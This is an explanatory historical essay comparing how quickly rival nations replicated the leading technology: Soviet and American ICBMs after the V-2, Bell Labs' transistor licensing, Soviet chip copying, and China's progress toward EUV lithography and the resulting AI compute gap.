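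The German scientists deserve much more credit for the R-1. In 1960 the CIA concluded that they had helped the Soviets get results much sooner, but that the Soviets could eventually have managed alone. Soviet engines were far behind in 1945, so the captured hardware and the people who could explain it probably saved several years. Any exact figure would be a guess, because nobody knows how quickly Korolev and Glushko could have built a large rocket with the same money and no V-2 to copy.

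In the United States, von Braun's team stayed together and had more influence, though mostly outside the ICBM programme. According to National Geographic, the team worked on missiles for the American military, first at Fort Bliss in Texas and then in Huntsville, Alabama, until it moved to NASA in 1960. Its Redstone missile was derived directly from the V-2.

The Air Force and the aircraft company Convair developed the first American ICBM, the Atlas. Convair's engineers began work on a long-range missile in 1946, lost their funding the next year and got it back in 1951. They made the Atlas's tanks from steel so thin that the rocket would collapse unless it was kept under pressure, a very different approach from the V-2's. But North American Aviation, which made the engines, had started out by studying and copying the V-2 engine. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team"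 and America's Military-Industrial Complex* argues that the German specialists were worth more to America than the captured equipment and papers. That is true of the first American satellite, but the captured engine probably mattered more to the Atlas than von Braun did.

### Why the R-7 flew first

In May 1954, the US Air Force gave the Atlas ICBM its highest priority, and the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered the R-7 ICBM. The R-7 flew an intercontinental distance 39 months later, and the Atlas did so after 54 months. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the American start delay was minus 39 months, counting from the R-7's flight, and the 15-month lag came entirely from a longer build time.

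| Milestone | Soviet Union | United States | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch attempt | 15 May 1957 | 11 June 1957 | United States 27 days behind |
| First flight over an intercontinental distance | 21 August 1957 | 28 November 1958 | United States 15 months behind |
| First satellite | 4 October 1957 | 31 January 1958 | United States almost 4 months behind |
| First ICBMs on alert | About January 1960 | October 1959 | Soviet Union about 2 months behind |

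The first two rows need qualifying. The Atlas that failed in June 1957 was a simplified test version without its central engine, so the Americans were more than 27 days behind. The R-7 that succeeded in August was a complete rocket but not yet a usable weapon. It flew 6,500 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula, where its dummy warhead broke up about 10 kilometres above the ground, and the same thing happened in September. The Atlas of November 1958 also flew farther, about 10,000 kilometres.

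The Soviet Union was quicker partly because it had never stopped building long-range missiles. It needed them more than the United States did, because American bombers could reach Soviet cities from bases in allied countries, while the first Soviet jet bomber meant for attacks on the United States fell far short of the necessary range. Stalin had been asking for a transatlantic weapon since 1947. By May 1954 Korolev's engineers had spent eight years building on the V-2, and during four of those years the American ICBM had no funding.

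The other reason was the weight of the warhead. Soviet designers had first planned a rocket of 170 to 200 tonnes that could carry three tonnes. In October 1953 Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, told them it would have to carry five or six. He was relying on a hurried report in which Andrei Sakharov promised a larger version of his layer-cake hydrogen bomb. That promise also sidetracked the bomb's theorists that winter. The larger bomb was never built, but the designers went ahead with the rocket meant to carry it, the R-7, which weighed 270 tonnes at launch and had almost 400 tonnes of thrust.

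American bomb designers, meanwhile, had found that they could make hydrogen bombs much lighter. This made the Air Force willing to commit to the Atlas and let Convair shrink the missile to about 120 tonnes, less than half the weight of the R-7. The American lead in bomb design therefore resulted in a less powerful rocket than the Soviet one.

Soviet engine builders relied on a workaround and had no secret that the Americans lacked. Glushko could not get a single large combustion chamber to burn steadily at the thrust he needed, so he fed four smaller ones from the same pumps, an idea that another Soviet designer had already tested. The rocket had 20 main chambers and 12 small steering chambers, and some of Korolev's critics doubted that all 32 could work together. The design was bulky, but it let the Soviets use engines they could already build.

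### Sputnik and Explorer

In July 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Korolev used the American plan to get approval for one of his own. Early in 1956 he told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he only had to replace the R-7's warhead with a satellite, so the extra cost would be small. Khrushchev agreed on condition that the satellite did not harm work on the missile.

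Korolev first planned to launch a scientific laboratory weighing more than a tonne. By late 1956 it was behind schedule, and the R-7's engines were slightly too inefficient to lift it. He was also worried about the Americans. That September von Braun's team had fired a Jupiter-C, a Redstone with extra stages, 5,300 kilometres from Florida, and Korolev wrongly believed that it had been a secret attempt to launch a satellite. He put the laboratory aside and had his staff build a much simpler satellite, an 84-kilogram polished metal sphere with two radio transmitters.

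This was Sputnik, and fear of the Americans also determined its launch date. Korolev had planned the launch for 6 October 1957, when an American scientist was due to give a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" at a conference in Washington. He suspected the Americans would launch a satellite to coincide with it. The secret police assured him they would not, but he moved the launch up to 4 October anyway.

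Korolev was wrong about the American plans, but the Jupiter-C launched in September 1956 could indeed have put a small satellite into orbit, a year before Sputnik, if it had carried a working final stage. The American government had instead chosen a Navy rocket called Vanguard and told the Army to stop its satellite work. According to Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, this was partly because the Army's programme was military and included former German rocket scientists. The government was so confident in Vanguard that it did not prepare the public for coming second.

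After the Soviets launched a second satellite on 3 November, with a dog on board, the Army received permission to attempt a launch. Vanguard exploded on the launch pad on 6 December. Von Braun's team and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a research centre in California, put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik. If the American effort began with the Army's go-ahead, the start delay was 35 days and the build time 84 days. But Lehman points out that the Army could move so quickly only because it had quietly kept its launch option open. It had tested the main parts of the rocket more than a year earlier. If the effort began with the announcement of July 1955, the start delay was minus 26 months and the build time 30 months. Either way, most of the four-month lag came from choosing Vanguard over the Army's rocket, which had been available all along.

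The Soviet lead in weight was more substantial. Explorer 1 weighed 14 kilograms and Sputnik 2 weighed 508. Khrushchev mocked the first Vanguard satellite, which was even lighter than Explorer 1, as a grapefruit. A rocket that could lift half a tonne into orbit could also carry a heavy warhead a long way, so the weights alarmed Americans more than the launch dates did. Few of them understood that the R-7 was so large because the Soviets had expected their hydrogen bombs to be heavy.

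### The missile gap

The Soviet Union had announced its ICBM in August 1957, but few Americans paid much attention until Sputnik made the claim believable. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, or by 1959 with an all-out effort. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The supposed "missile gap" became a central issue in the 1960 presidential election, and Lehman thinks it may have helped decide the result.

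There was a missile gap, but the United States was ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had believed in the Soviet lead, later wrote that, according to a secret American estimate in 1961, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, and the United States had about forty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* uses his account to warn against mistaken races. Ellsberg may have remembered the estimate as more exact than it was. The official intelligence estimate of September 1961 was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Even 25 was far below what the analysts had predicted three years earlier.

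The Soviets built so few R-7s because the same features that made it a good satellite launcher made it a poor weapon. Its first launch platform was 250 metres long and needed 30,000 cubic metres of concrete, so it was expensive and impossible to hide. Fuelling the early version took almost five hours, and the crew had to keep topping up the liquid oxygen because it boiled away. An enemy that struck first could have destroyed the missile before it was ready. Soviet leaders chose to wait for smaller missiles that crews could keep fuelled.

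American analysts had treated a demonstration as the start of mass production. They had made the opposite mistake with the atomic bomb, doubting that the Soviets could find enough uranium. In 1958 they had good evidence that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs, but they assumed it would want hundreds of this model. Some people in the Army and Navy disagreed, but the higher estimates prevailed.

The Bulletin argues that the false alarm hastened the arrival of ICBMs. The alarm can't have hastened the first ones much, because the Atlas had been a top priority since 1954 and had flown its full range within 14 months of Sputnik's launch. It had a greater effect on later weapons. Three months after Sputnik, the Pentagon sped up Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater. To save time, the Navy took a submarine already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section with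 16 missile tubes. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960. Lehman thinks a completely new submarine design would have taken about five years longer.

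## The transistor and Bell Labs' licences

AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the transistor in December 1947. Two German physicists in Paris had a very similar device working six months later, and three British firms reproduced Bell's transistor within weeks of its announcement. From late 1951 AT&T sold licences to American and foreign companies and taught them how to make transistors. Even with this help, Britain began production about a year after the United States. It was four years behind with the first silicon transistor, which a former Bell scientist developed at Texas Instruments.

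A transistor switches and amplifies electric current. Vacuum tubes previously did both jobs, but they were bulky and often burned out. In the late 1940s, the US Navy estimated that tube problems kept 60 percent of its electrical equipment from working satisfactorily, according to Morris in *The growth and decline of the semiconductor industry within the U.K.* (1994).

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor by placing two metal points very close together on a sliver of germanium. Germanium is a semiconductor, a material whose ability to conduct electricity changes greatly when small amounts of impurities or charge are added. A signal at one point sent positive charges into the germanium, which let a larger current flow through the other point. Bell Labs kept this "point-contact" transistor secret for six months before announcing it on 30 June 1948.

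### A second transistor in Paris

Herbert Mataré spent the war developing crystal detectors for German radar, work that became urgent after a British radar set came down near Rotterdam. While testing a detector with two metal points, he noticed that the voltage on one sometimes affected the current through the other, but he had no time to pursue it. After the war, he and Heinrich Welker, who had learned to purify germanium for the same radar programme, went to work for a Westinghouse subsidiary in Paris. With purer germanium from Welker, Mataré got consistent amplification in June 1948.

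Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed the Transistor*, concludes that the two men worked independently, because Bell's secrecy left them no way of knowing about its device. They were six months behind Bell. Both groups benefited greatly from wartime radar research, which had produced much purer germanium than before. The French patent application came in August, after Bell's announcement, and its explanation of the physics probably drew on Bell's.

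By May 1949 the Paris group was making small numbers of its "transistrons" for the French telephone system. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, began commercial production only in 1951, so France was arguably first to put transistors into service. But the French government was more interested in nuclear physics, and its support for the laboratory dwindled. Welker left for Siemens in Germany in 1951. Mataré started a company in Düsseldorf the next year, and in 1953 it exhibited what was probably the world's first transistor radio. The Soviet Union and Japan had similarly made little use of the good magnetrons they built early on.

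### Why AT&T taught its competitors

In 1949 the American government sued to break up AT&T for abusing its monopoly, so the company's managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices for transistor licences. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly.

The armed forces were also eager for transistors. Senior defence officials saw the device a week before the public did, and the government bought all of Western Electric's early output. The military would have liked more secrecy, but it also wanted several suppliers, and those suppliers needed to know how to make transistors.

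Bell's engineers had their own reason to favour licensing. Their first transistors were noisy and unstable, and no two behaved quite alike. Jack Morton, one of the engineers, argued that Bell could learn from what other companies did with the device. Rolls-Royce had been similarly relaxed about selling jet engines to the Soviet Union, but because it was counting on staying ahead of its customers.

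Bell held its first transistor symposium from 17 to 21 September 1951. The military services nominated the nearly 300 guests, according to Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951). The guests heard about how transistors behaved and their uses, but little about how to manufacture them. An engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell saved its deepest process secrets for companies that took out a patent licence.

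Licensees paid Bell a $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5 percent of a transistor's selling price at first and 2 percent from 1953. Philips had exchanged patent rights with Bell in 1947 but still needed a licence, because that deal did not cover the transistor's main uses (Burgess, 2009).

The licensees attended a second symposium in April 1952. Bell's own history, quoted in EEJournal, lists 26 American companies and 14 foreign ones. Over about nine days, more than 100 engineers learned how to grow germanium crystals and turn them into transistors, and they toured Western Electric's new factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell also revealed a method of purifying germanium that it had kept secret for almost two years. Its two-volume account of the course became known as "Ma Bell's Cookbook". Because the visitors could ask questions and watch the work, they also picked up some of the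 tacit knowledge that wasn't in the books.

British experience shows why the lessons were worth paying for. Three firms had built working point-contact transistors within six weeks of the 1948 announcement, without a licence or any training. But Morris thinks it was far harder to make large numbers that all behaved alike, and no British factory was doing that before the 1952 symposium. Several started soon afterwards, though they might have managed it by themselves a little later, since Western Electric had only just worked out how.

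### What the licences changed

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, tried to measure the combined effect of the licences and training. They compared 72 patents by Bell's transistor researchers with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1952. Until then, later patents had cited both groups at similar rates. After the second symposium, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose sharply. The increase exceeded the comparison group's by about 135 percent of that group's average number of citations, and young and small firms accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

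Firms that had attended the symposia responded most strongly relative to their usual patenting, although most of the extra citations came from firms that had not attended. This suggests that both the teaching and the right to use the patents mattered, but Nagler and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the two. They also cannot tell whether the licences led to more inventions or to the same inventions sooner, and only the timing matters for a replication lag.

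The 135 percent figure also needs some caution because it measures interest in the Bell group's whole body of work. The study includes the researchers' patents on related subjects, and the average one was published around 1945, before the transistor existed. A fair comparison is hard to find for one of the most important inventions of the century, but the result held up when the study instead compared citations of the same Bell patents from different industries.

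In January 1956 AT&T settled the government's lawsuit with a consent decree. It kept its telephone monopoly but had to license all its existing patents free of charge, and later ones for reasonable royalties. Citations of the transistor patents did not rise further after that, so access to the patents seems to have mattered more than the price of a licence.

The decree also covered thousands of patents unrelated to transistors. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and found a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's. A 2017 version of the study put the increase at 17 percent, mostly from young and small companies. There was no such increase in telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors out of the market.

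### Gordon Teal and the silicon transistor

Germanium transistors stopped working properly above about 70 to 80 degrees Celsius, a limit too low for many military uses. Silicon could stand more heat but was harder to purify and to grow into good crystals. Gordon Teal began working on silicon crystals at Bell in 1951.

Burgess (2011) writes that Texas Instruments, then a small company, told its employees in March 1952 that it had bought a transistor licence. That autumn it hired Teal. In May 1954 it began producing the first commercial silicon transistors, and Morris writes that it had no competition for three years. Dozens of other firms had the same licence and cookbook, including much larger ones such as General Electric and RCA. The obvious difference was Teal, who had more than a year's experience with silicon when he arrived. By 1957 Texas Instruments was the world's leading semiconductor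 manufacturer, and it remained so until 1985.

British firms also saw the need for silicon. Plessey and Ferranti started work on it in 1953 under military contracts, a year before the Texas transistor went into production. In 1958 Ferranti became the first British company to sell a range of silicon transistors. Counting from those contracts, the British start delay was minus one year and the build time about five years. Teal had started two years before the British and took only three years, so about half of the four-year British lag came from starting later and half from working more slowly.

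Ferranti used diffusion rather than copying the Texas design. In this newer process, impurities seep into hot silicon and form thin, precise layers. Bell had taught it at a third symposium in January 1956, and Ferranti brought its first silicon transistors to market about two years later. The lag would probably have been longer without the symposium.

Morris gives several reasons why British work was slow. Britain had no equivalent of Bell Labs from which firms could hire someone like Teal. It had too few semiconductor makers to support specialised suppliers, so they often had to import silicon and equipment or build their own machines. The American government also paid roughly twice the commercial price for early transistors, which helped firms build up large-scale production. The British military market was too small to have the same effect.

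### How far behind the other countries were

John Tilton's 1971 book on semiconductors was one of the first studies of how a new technology spreads across national borders. That was its main novelty, according to McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*. Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, took from Tilton the dates when American firms first produced each device commercially. Setting them beside the British dates in Morris gives these lags:

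| Device | First production in the United States | First production in Britain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-contact transistor | 1951 | 1952 | 1 year |
| Germanium alloy transistor | 1952 | 1953–55 | 1 to 3 years |
| Silicon transistor | 1954 | 1958 | 4 years |
| Transistor made by diffusion | 1956 | 1958 | 2 years |

The alloy transistor was sturdier than the point-contact type and easier to mass-produce. Its makers melted small beads of another metal into a slice of germanium, so it needed no delicate metal points.

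The last two rows are both based on Ferranti's 1958 transistors. Morris himself puts Britain only one or two years behind in silicon technology at that time.

The first row dates British production from 1952, when Standard Telephones and Cables began, but that company belonged to the American firm ITT. A British-owned company, Associated Electrical Industries, followed in 1953, so the lag for British-owned firms was two years. Tilton's measures of lag don't account for ownership, but it matters to a government that fears losing its supply in a crisis. Texas Instruments also opened a silicon transistor line in England in 1958, and Morris says that American-owned plants there sometimes sent promising research, and even the staff doing it, back to the parent company.

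The difference in quantity was larger than the lags suggest. In 1957 American factories made about 50 million transistors and British ones about 4 million, roughly a twelfth as many. But American firms had sold only 1.25 million in 1955, so Britain was less than two years behind in volume.

In Japan, Kobe Kogyo was the first company to make and sell transistors. It held a reception in Tokyo in January 1954, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. That date puts Japan two to three years behind Western Electric. The struggling young company that became Sony took out its licence in 1953. Its co-founder, Masaru Ibuka, wanted to build a transistor radio. Computer History Museum's *1952* lists Sony among those at the second symposium, but Sony did not yet have a licence. Its first transistor radio went on sale in 1955, and its 1957 pocket model sold more than 1.5 million units.

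That year Sony also introduced the tunnel diode, a very fast semiconductor device that no American firm had yet sold. Morton had hoped that licensees would produce this kind of advance. Bell also kept its own position while teaching them, producing about 40 percent of the industry's major innovations between 1952 and 1961.

The Soviet Union took no part in the symposia, and even visitors from allied countries needed security clearance. Soviet engineers could still read the American journals, and a commercial publisher later sold an edition of the cookbook. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Victor Tsvetov* (2013), Tsvetov, an engineer at the Svetlana company, recalls that a semiconductor institute opened in Moscow in 1953 and designed the alloy transistors that Svetlana was the first to mass-produce. Svetlana began semiconductor work in early 1956, so the Soviet Union trailed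 General Electric's 1952 alloy transistor by at least four years, compared with one to three for Britain.

British firms also had richer customers and easier access to American equipment, so Bell's teaching may not explain all of the difference. Tsvetov was also describing mass production, and Soviet laboratories may have been much closer behind. *Initial stages of the development of semiconductor electronics in the Soviet union* (Stafeev, 2010) reviews early Soviet results that were important to the field's development but are now almost unknown. Soviet engineers were still designing their own devices at this stage, years before Soviet industry turned to copying American integrated circuits.

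## Advanced chips, from Soviet copies to Chinese lithography

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of semiconductor that contains many transistors and their connections. American engineers invented it in 1958 and 1959. The Soviet Union soon began copying American chips and computers, and in the 1970s and 1980s its copies usually appeared five to seven years after the originals. China used imported machines to match one important generation of Taiwanese chips after about five years. But nobody has reported a working Chinese chip made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which leading factories elsewhere have used in volume production since 2019.

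### Why each generation is harder to make

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, which had licensed the transistor from Bell, built the first integrated circuit in September 1958. Someone had to connect its parts by hand with fine wires. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, in California, worked out how to lay the connections on the surface of a silicon chip during manufacture. Factories could then make a whole circuit in one series of steps, and they improved chips mainly by making everything on them smaller.

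Gordon Moore, another of Fairchild's founders, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. At that rate, a rival five years behind can fit fewer than a fifth as many transistors on a chip.

Factories make these patterns by lithography, which *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares to developing a photograph. Light passes through a mask that carries the circuit pattern and falls on a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The factory repeats this dozens of times, and each layer must line up with those beneath it. Smaller patterns need shorter-wavelength light and more exact alignment. They also need purer materials, because a speck that did no harm on an older chip can ruin a newer one.

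The share of chips that work is the yield. In a simple model, it depends on the chip's area *A* and the number of fatal defects per unit of area *D*:

yield = e^(−*AD*)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 percent of chips measuring one square centimetre will work, as will about 45 percent of chips measuring eight square centimetres, roughly the size of a large AI chip. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yields fall to 61 and 2 percent. Manufacturers can rescue some large chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a factory that makes phone chips profitably may still be unable to make AI chips profitably. A rival can study the layout of a finished chip under a microscope but, as with a jet engine's turbine blade, can't see how many faulty ones the maker threw away or how the maker reduced that number.

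### The order to copy

In the early 1960s a Soviet student returned from a year in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments chip, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022). Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, gave his engineers three months to copy it exactly. Engineers in Riga were making a simple germanium chip of their own at about the same time, so the country had people who could design one. But copying looked faster and safer, as it had with the atomic bomb.

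IBM's System/360, first delivered in 1965, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to build a compatible family, known as Ryad. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computers, opposed the plan. Its supporters mainly wanted IBM's software, because a compatible machine could run thousands of programs that Soviet programmers would otherwise have had to write.

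A Soviet commission for military industry collected requests for designs and equipment from the ministries and passed them to the KGB and military intelligence, which supplied them. Western governments learned how organised this was in 1981, when a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving France thousands of documents. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of American VAX computers on their way to the Soviet Union. The manufacturer's engineers later etched a VAX chip with a message in clumsy Russian about stealing the very best, meant for anyone who took the chip apart.

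| American product | First delivered or sold | Soviet equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 computers | 1965 | About 1972 | About 7 years |
| Intel 8080 processor | 1974 | In use by 1979 | Up to 5 years |
| Intel 8086 processor | 1978 | About 1985 | About 7 years |

The Soviet dates for the two processors are for first known use and the end of development, so the lags are approximate, but they show no sign of shrinking. An American government report of September 1985 estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, largely because of Western equipment. The government was pressing for tighter export controls at the time and had reason to stress how much the Soviets had gained. But the overall lead could have shrunk even if the lags for the processors did not, if Soviet factories in general were improving while each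 new American design still took as long to copy.

### Did copying cause the lag?

Miller argues that the policy of copying condemned the Soviet Union to stay behind. If every copy takes five years, the copier stays five years behind for as long as it goes on copying. Chips also improved so quickly that a copy was often out of date by the time it reached the factory. And engineers couldn't learn how to make a chip just by having a stolen one, which Miller compares to trying to learn how to bake a cake from a stolen cake.

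The policy of copying does not by itself explain the Soviet lag, because other firms copied and did well. The American company AMD copied Intel's 8080 without a licence, working partly from photographs of the chip, and was selling its version by 1975. The Soviet copy came about four years later. AMD had experienced engineers, good suppliers nearby and customers who wanted a second source. Soviet factories had impure chemicals and unreliable machines. CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries, stopped them from openly buying better ones. The factories could get machines through smugglers, but without anyone to install them or a steady supply of spare parts.

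Original designs had these problems too. Lebedev's BESM-6 computer, which went into production in 1968, performed about a million operations a second, roughly a third as many as the American CDC 6600 of 1964.

Miller also blames political interference, dependence on military customers and the lack of an international supply chain, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Weak Soviet factories better explain why a copy took five years instead of one, while the policy of copying explains why the Soviet Union had little chance of getting ahead even when its factories improved. The added effect of export controls is harder to judge, because a Soviet factory with legal access to American machines would still have had no large consumer market to learn from.

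### How extreme ultraviolet lithography works

By the 1980s chipmakers knew that the light they were using would eventually be too coarse. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* depends on the process and is hard to push much below 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They place water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lets them print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an aperture of only 0.33, it can print features of about 12 nanometres.

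These figures don't match the names of chip generations, such as "7-nanometre", which are now only labels. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, lists water-immersion DUV machines as suitable for generations from 45 down to 7 nanometres. To reach 7 nanometres, factories expose the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, a method called multipatterning.

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin, because no lamp or ordinary laser produces enough EUV light. A generator releases 50,000 drops of tin a second, each 30 micrometres across. A powerful laser hits every drop and turns it into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a reflective mask and then project a smaller image of the mask onto the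 wafer. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections, and a weak light source would make the machine far too slow.

ASML, the Dutch company that sells the finished lithography machines, reportedly makes only 15 percent of each one itself. VerWey counts 5,000 suppliers and 100,000 parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which are among the most flawless objects ever made and take months each to produce. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies lasers, and the light source comes from Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns. A finished machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers.

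### From an unbelievable image to volume production

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT told a conference that he had made an image by bending X-rays, and his audience seemed not to believe him. That year, reviewers for the American government rejected a related idea from AT&T Bell Laboratories, writing that nobody would ever need 0.1-micrometre features on silicon chips. American weapons laboratories took up the work later in the decade, and in 1992 the chipmaker Intel approved $200 million for it.

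ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the company shipped sample machines to customers in 2006. In 2008, AMD and IBM reported a working test chip with one layer printed by EUV. ASML delivered what it called production-ready machines in 2013, but TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea did not make advanced chips in volume with EUV until 2019. It therefore took about seven years to go from a prototype to a working chip, and eleven more to reach economic production.

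VerWey points out that much of this research appeared in journals, patents and conference papers. ASML's competitors could read it too, but no other company has a commercial EUV machine.

### What China makes without it

In 2019 the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. Chinese factories rely instead on imported DUV machines and multipatterning. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018. About five years later, in 2023, the Chinese electronics company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*.

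Moving beyond 7 nanometres has been harder. A teardown of a newer Kirin processor found that SMIC was packing transistors more tightly but still using a 7-nanometre-class process, and that the chip was much less efficient than foreign competitors (Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). TSMC is already making 2-nanometre chips. Each extra exposure in multipatterning adds cost and another chance of a defect, so SMIC can make better chips this way only by accepting lower yields.

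China also depends on foreign companies for the older machines, and imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun making immersion machines and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

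Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said that a handful of machines did not prove readiness for mass production, which depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. The bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) suggests the mid-2030s for a harder milestone, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. It was written a month before the news about Aishengna, which is a reason to expect a somewhat earlier date.

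### The machine in Shenzhen

*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The project had used people and hardware much as the Soviet rocket programme did after 1945. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 or more. The team included retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML, who worked under false names. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from older lithography machines while cameras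 filmed their desks. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus.

| EUV milestone | ASML and its customers | China | Lag by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 | About 24 years |
| First working test chip | 2008 | None reported | At least 18 years |
| Chips in volume production | 2019 | Not yet | At least 7 years |

The last lag is still growing, and it is the shortest only because ASML reached that milestone most recently. If China's full-scale effort began with the 2019 recruitment drive, the start delay for volume production was close to zero, so nearly all of the lag will be build time.

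At ASML's pace, a first working chip between 2028 and 2030 would lead to volume production around 2040. China should be able to move faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who made it work. But its prototype fills almost a factory floor, has much poorer optics than ASML's machines, and contains parts salvaged from old ASML equipment or made by the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but an industry would need a steady supply of new ones. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as their starting point for forecasting large-scale production, which seems reasonable, though ASML is the only precedent.

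A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source in October 2026 and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produced 15 watts and that the company was still three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts to be fast enough for volume production. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean experts thought such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and persuade Western governments that export controls were useless. One of them said that an earlier Chinese DUV machine had caused a stir, but that he had never heard of anyone using it in mass production.

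ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). ASML's chief executive had given the same figure in 2024. American experts similarly kept predicting that the Soviet atomic bomb was "five years" away as the years passed. Fouquet also thinks that selling China older machines, with a 2015 design, preserves the lead better than a complete ban, which would push Chinese firms to develop their own. Rolls-Royce was equally confident of staying ahead when it sold jet engines to Moscow. Both companies had a commercial interest in selling, but Fouquet is withholding ASML's best machines from China.

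### What the lag means for AI

China's weaker chips limit the computing power of its data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. They estimated each building's power capacity from its visible cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were probably inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

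That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Uncertainty about Horinger alone puts the range at 3 to 12 percent. This compares only two sites, and two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei's total output is even smaller relative to Nvidia's, at roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

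Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor to feed it data. Epoch AI, the research group that produced these estimates, calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will have grown from nearly three times to nine, so Huawei's weaker processors will also hold it back more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

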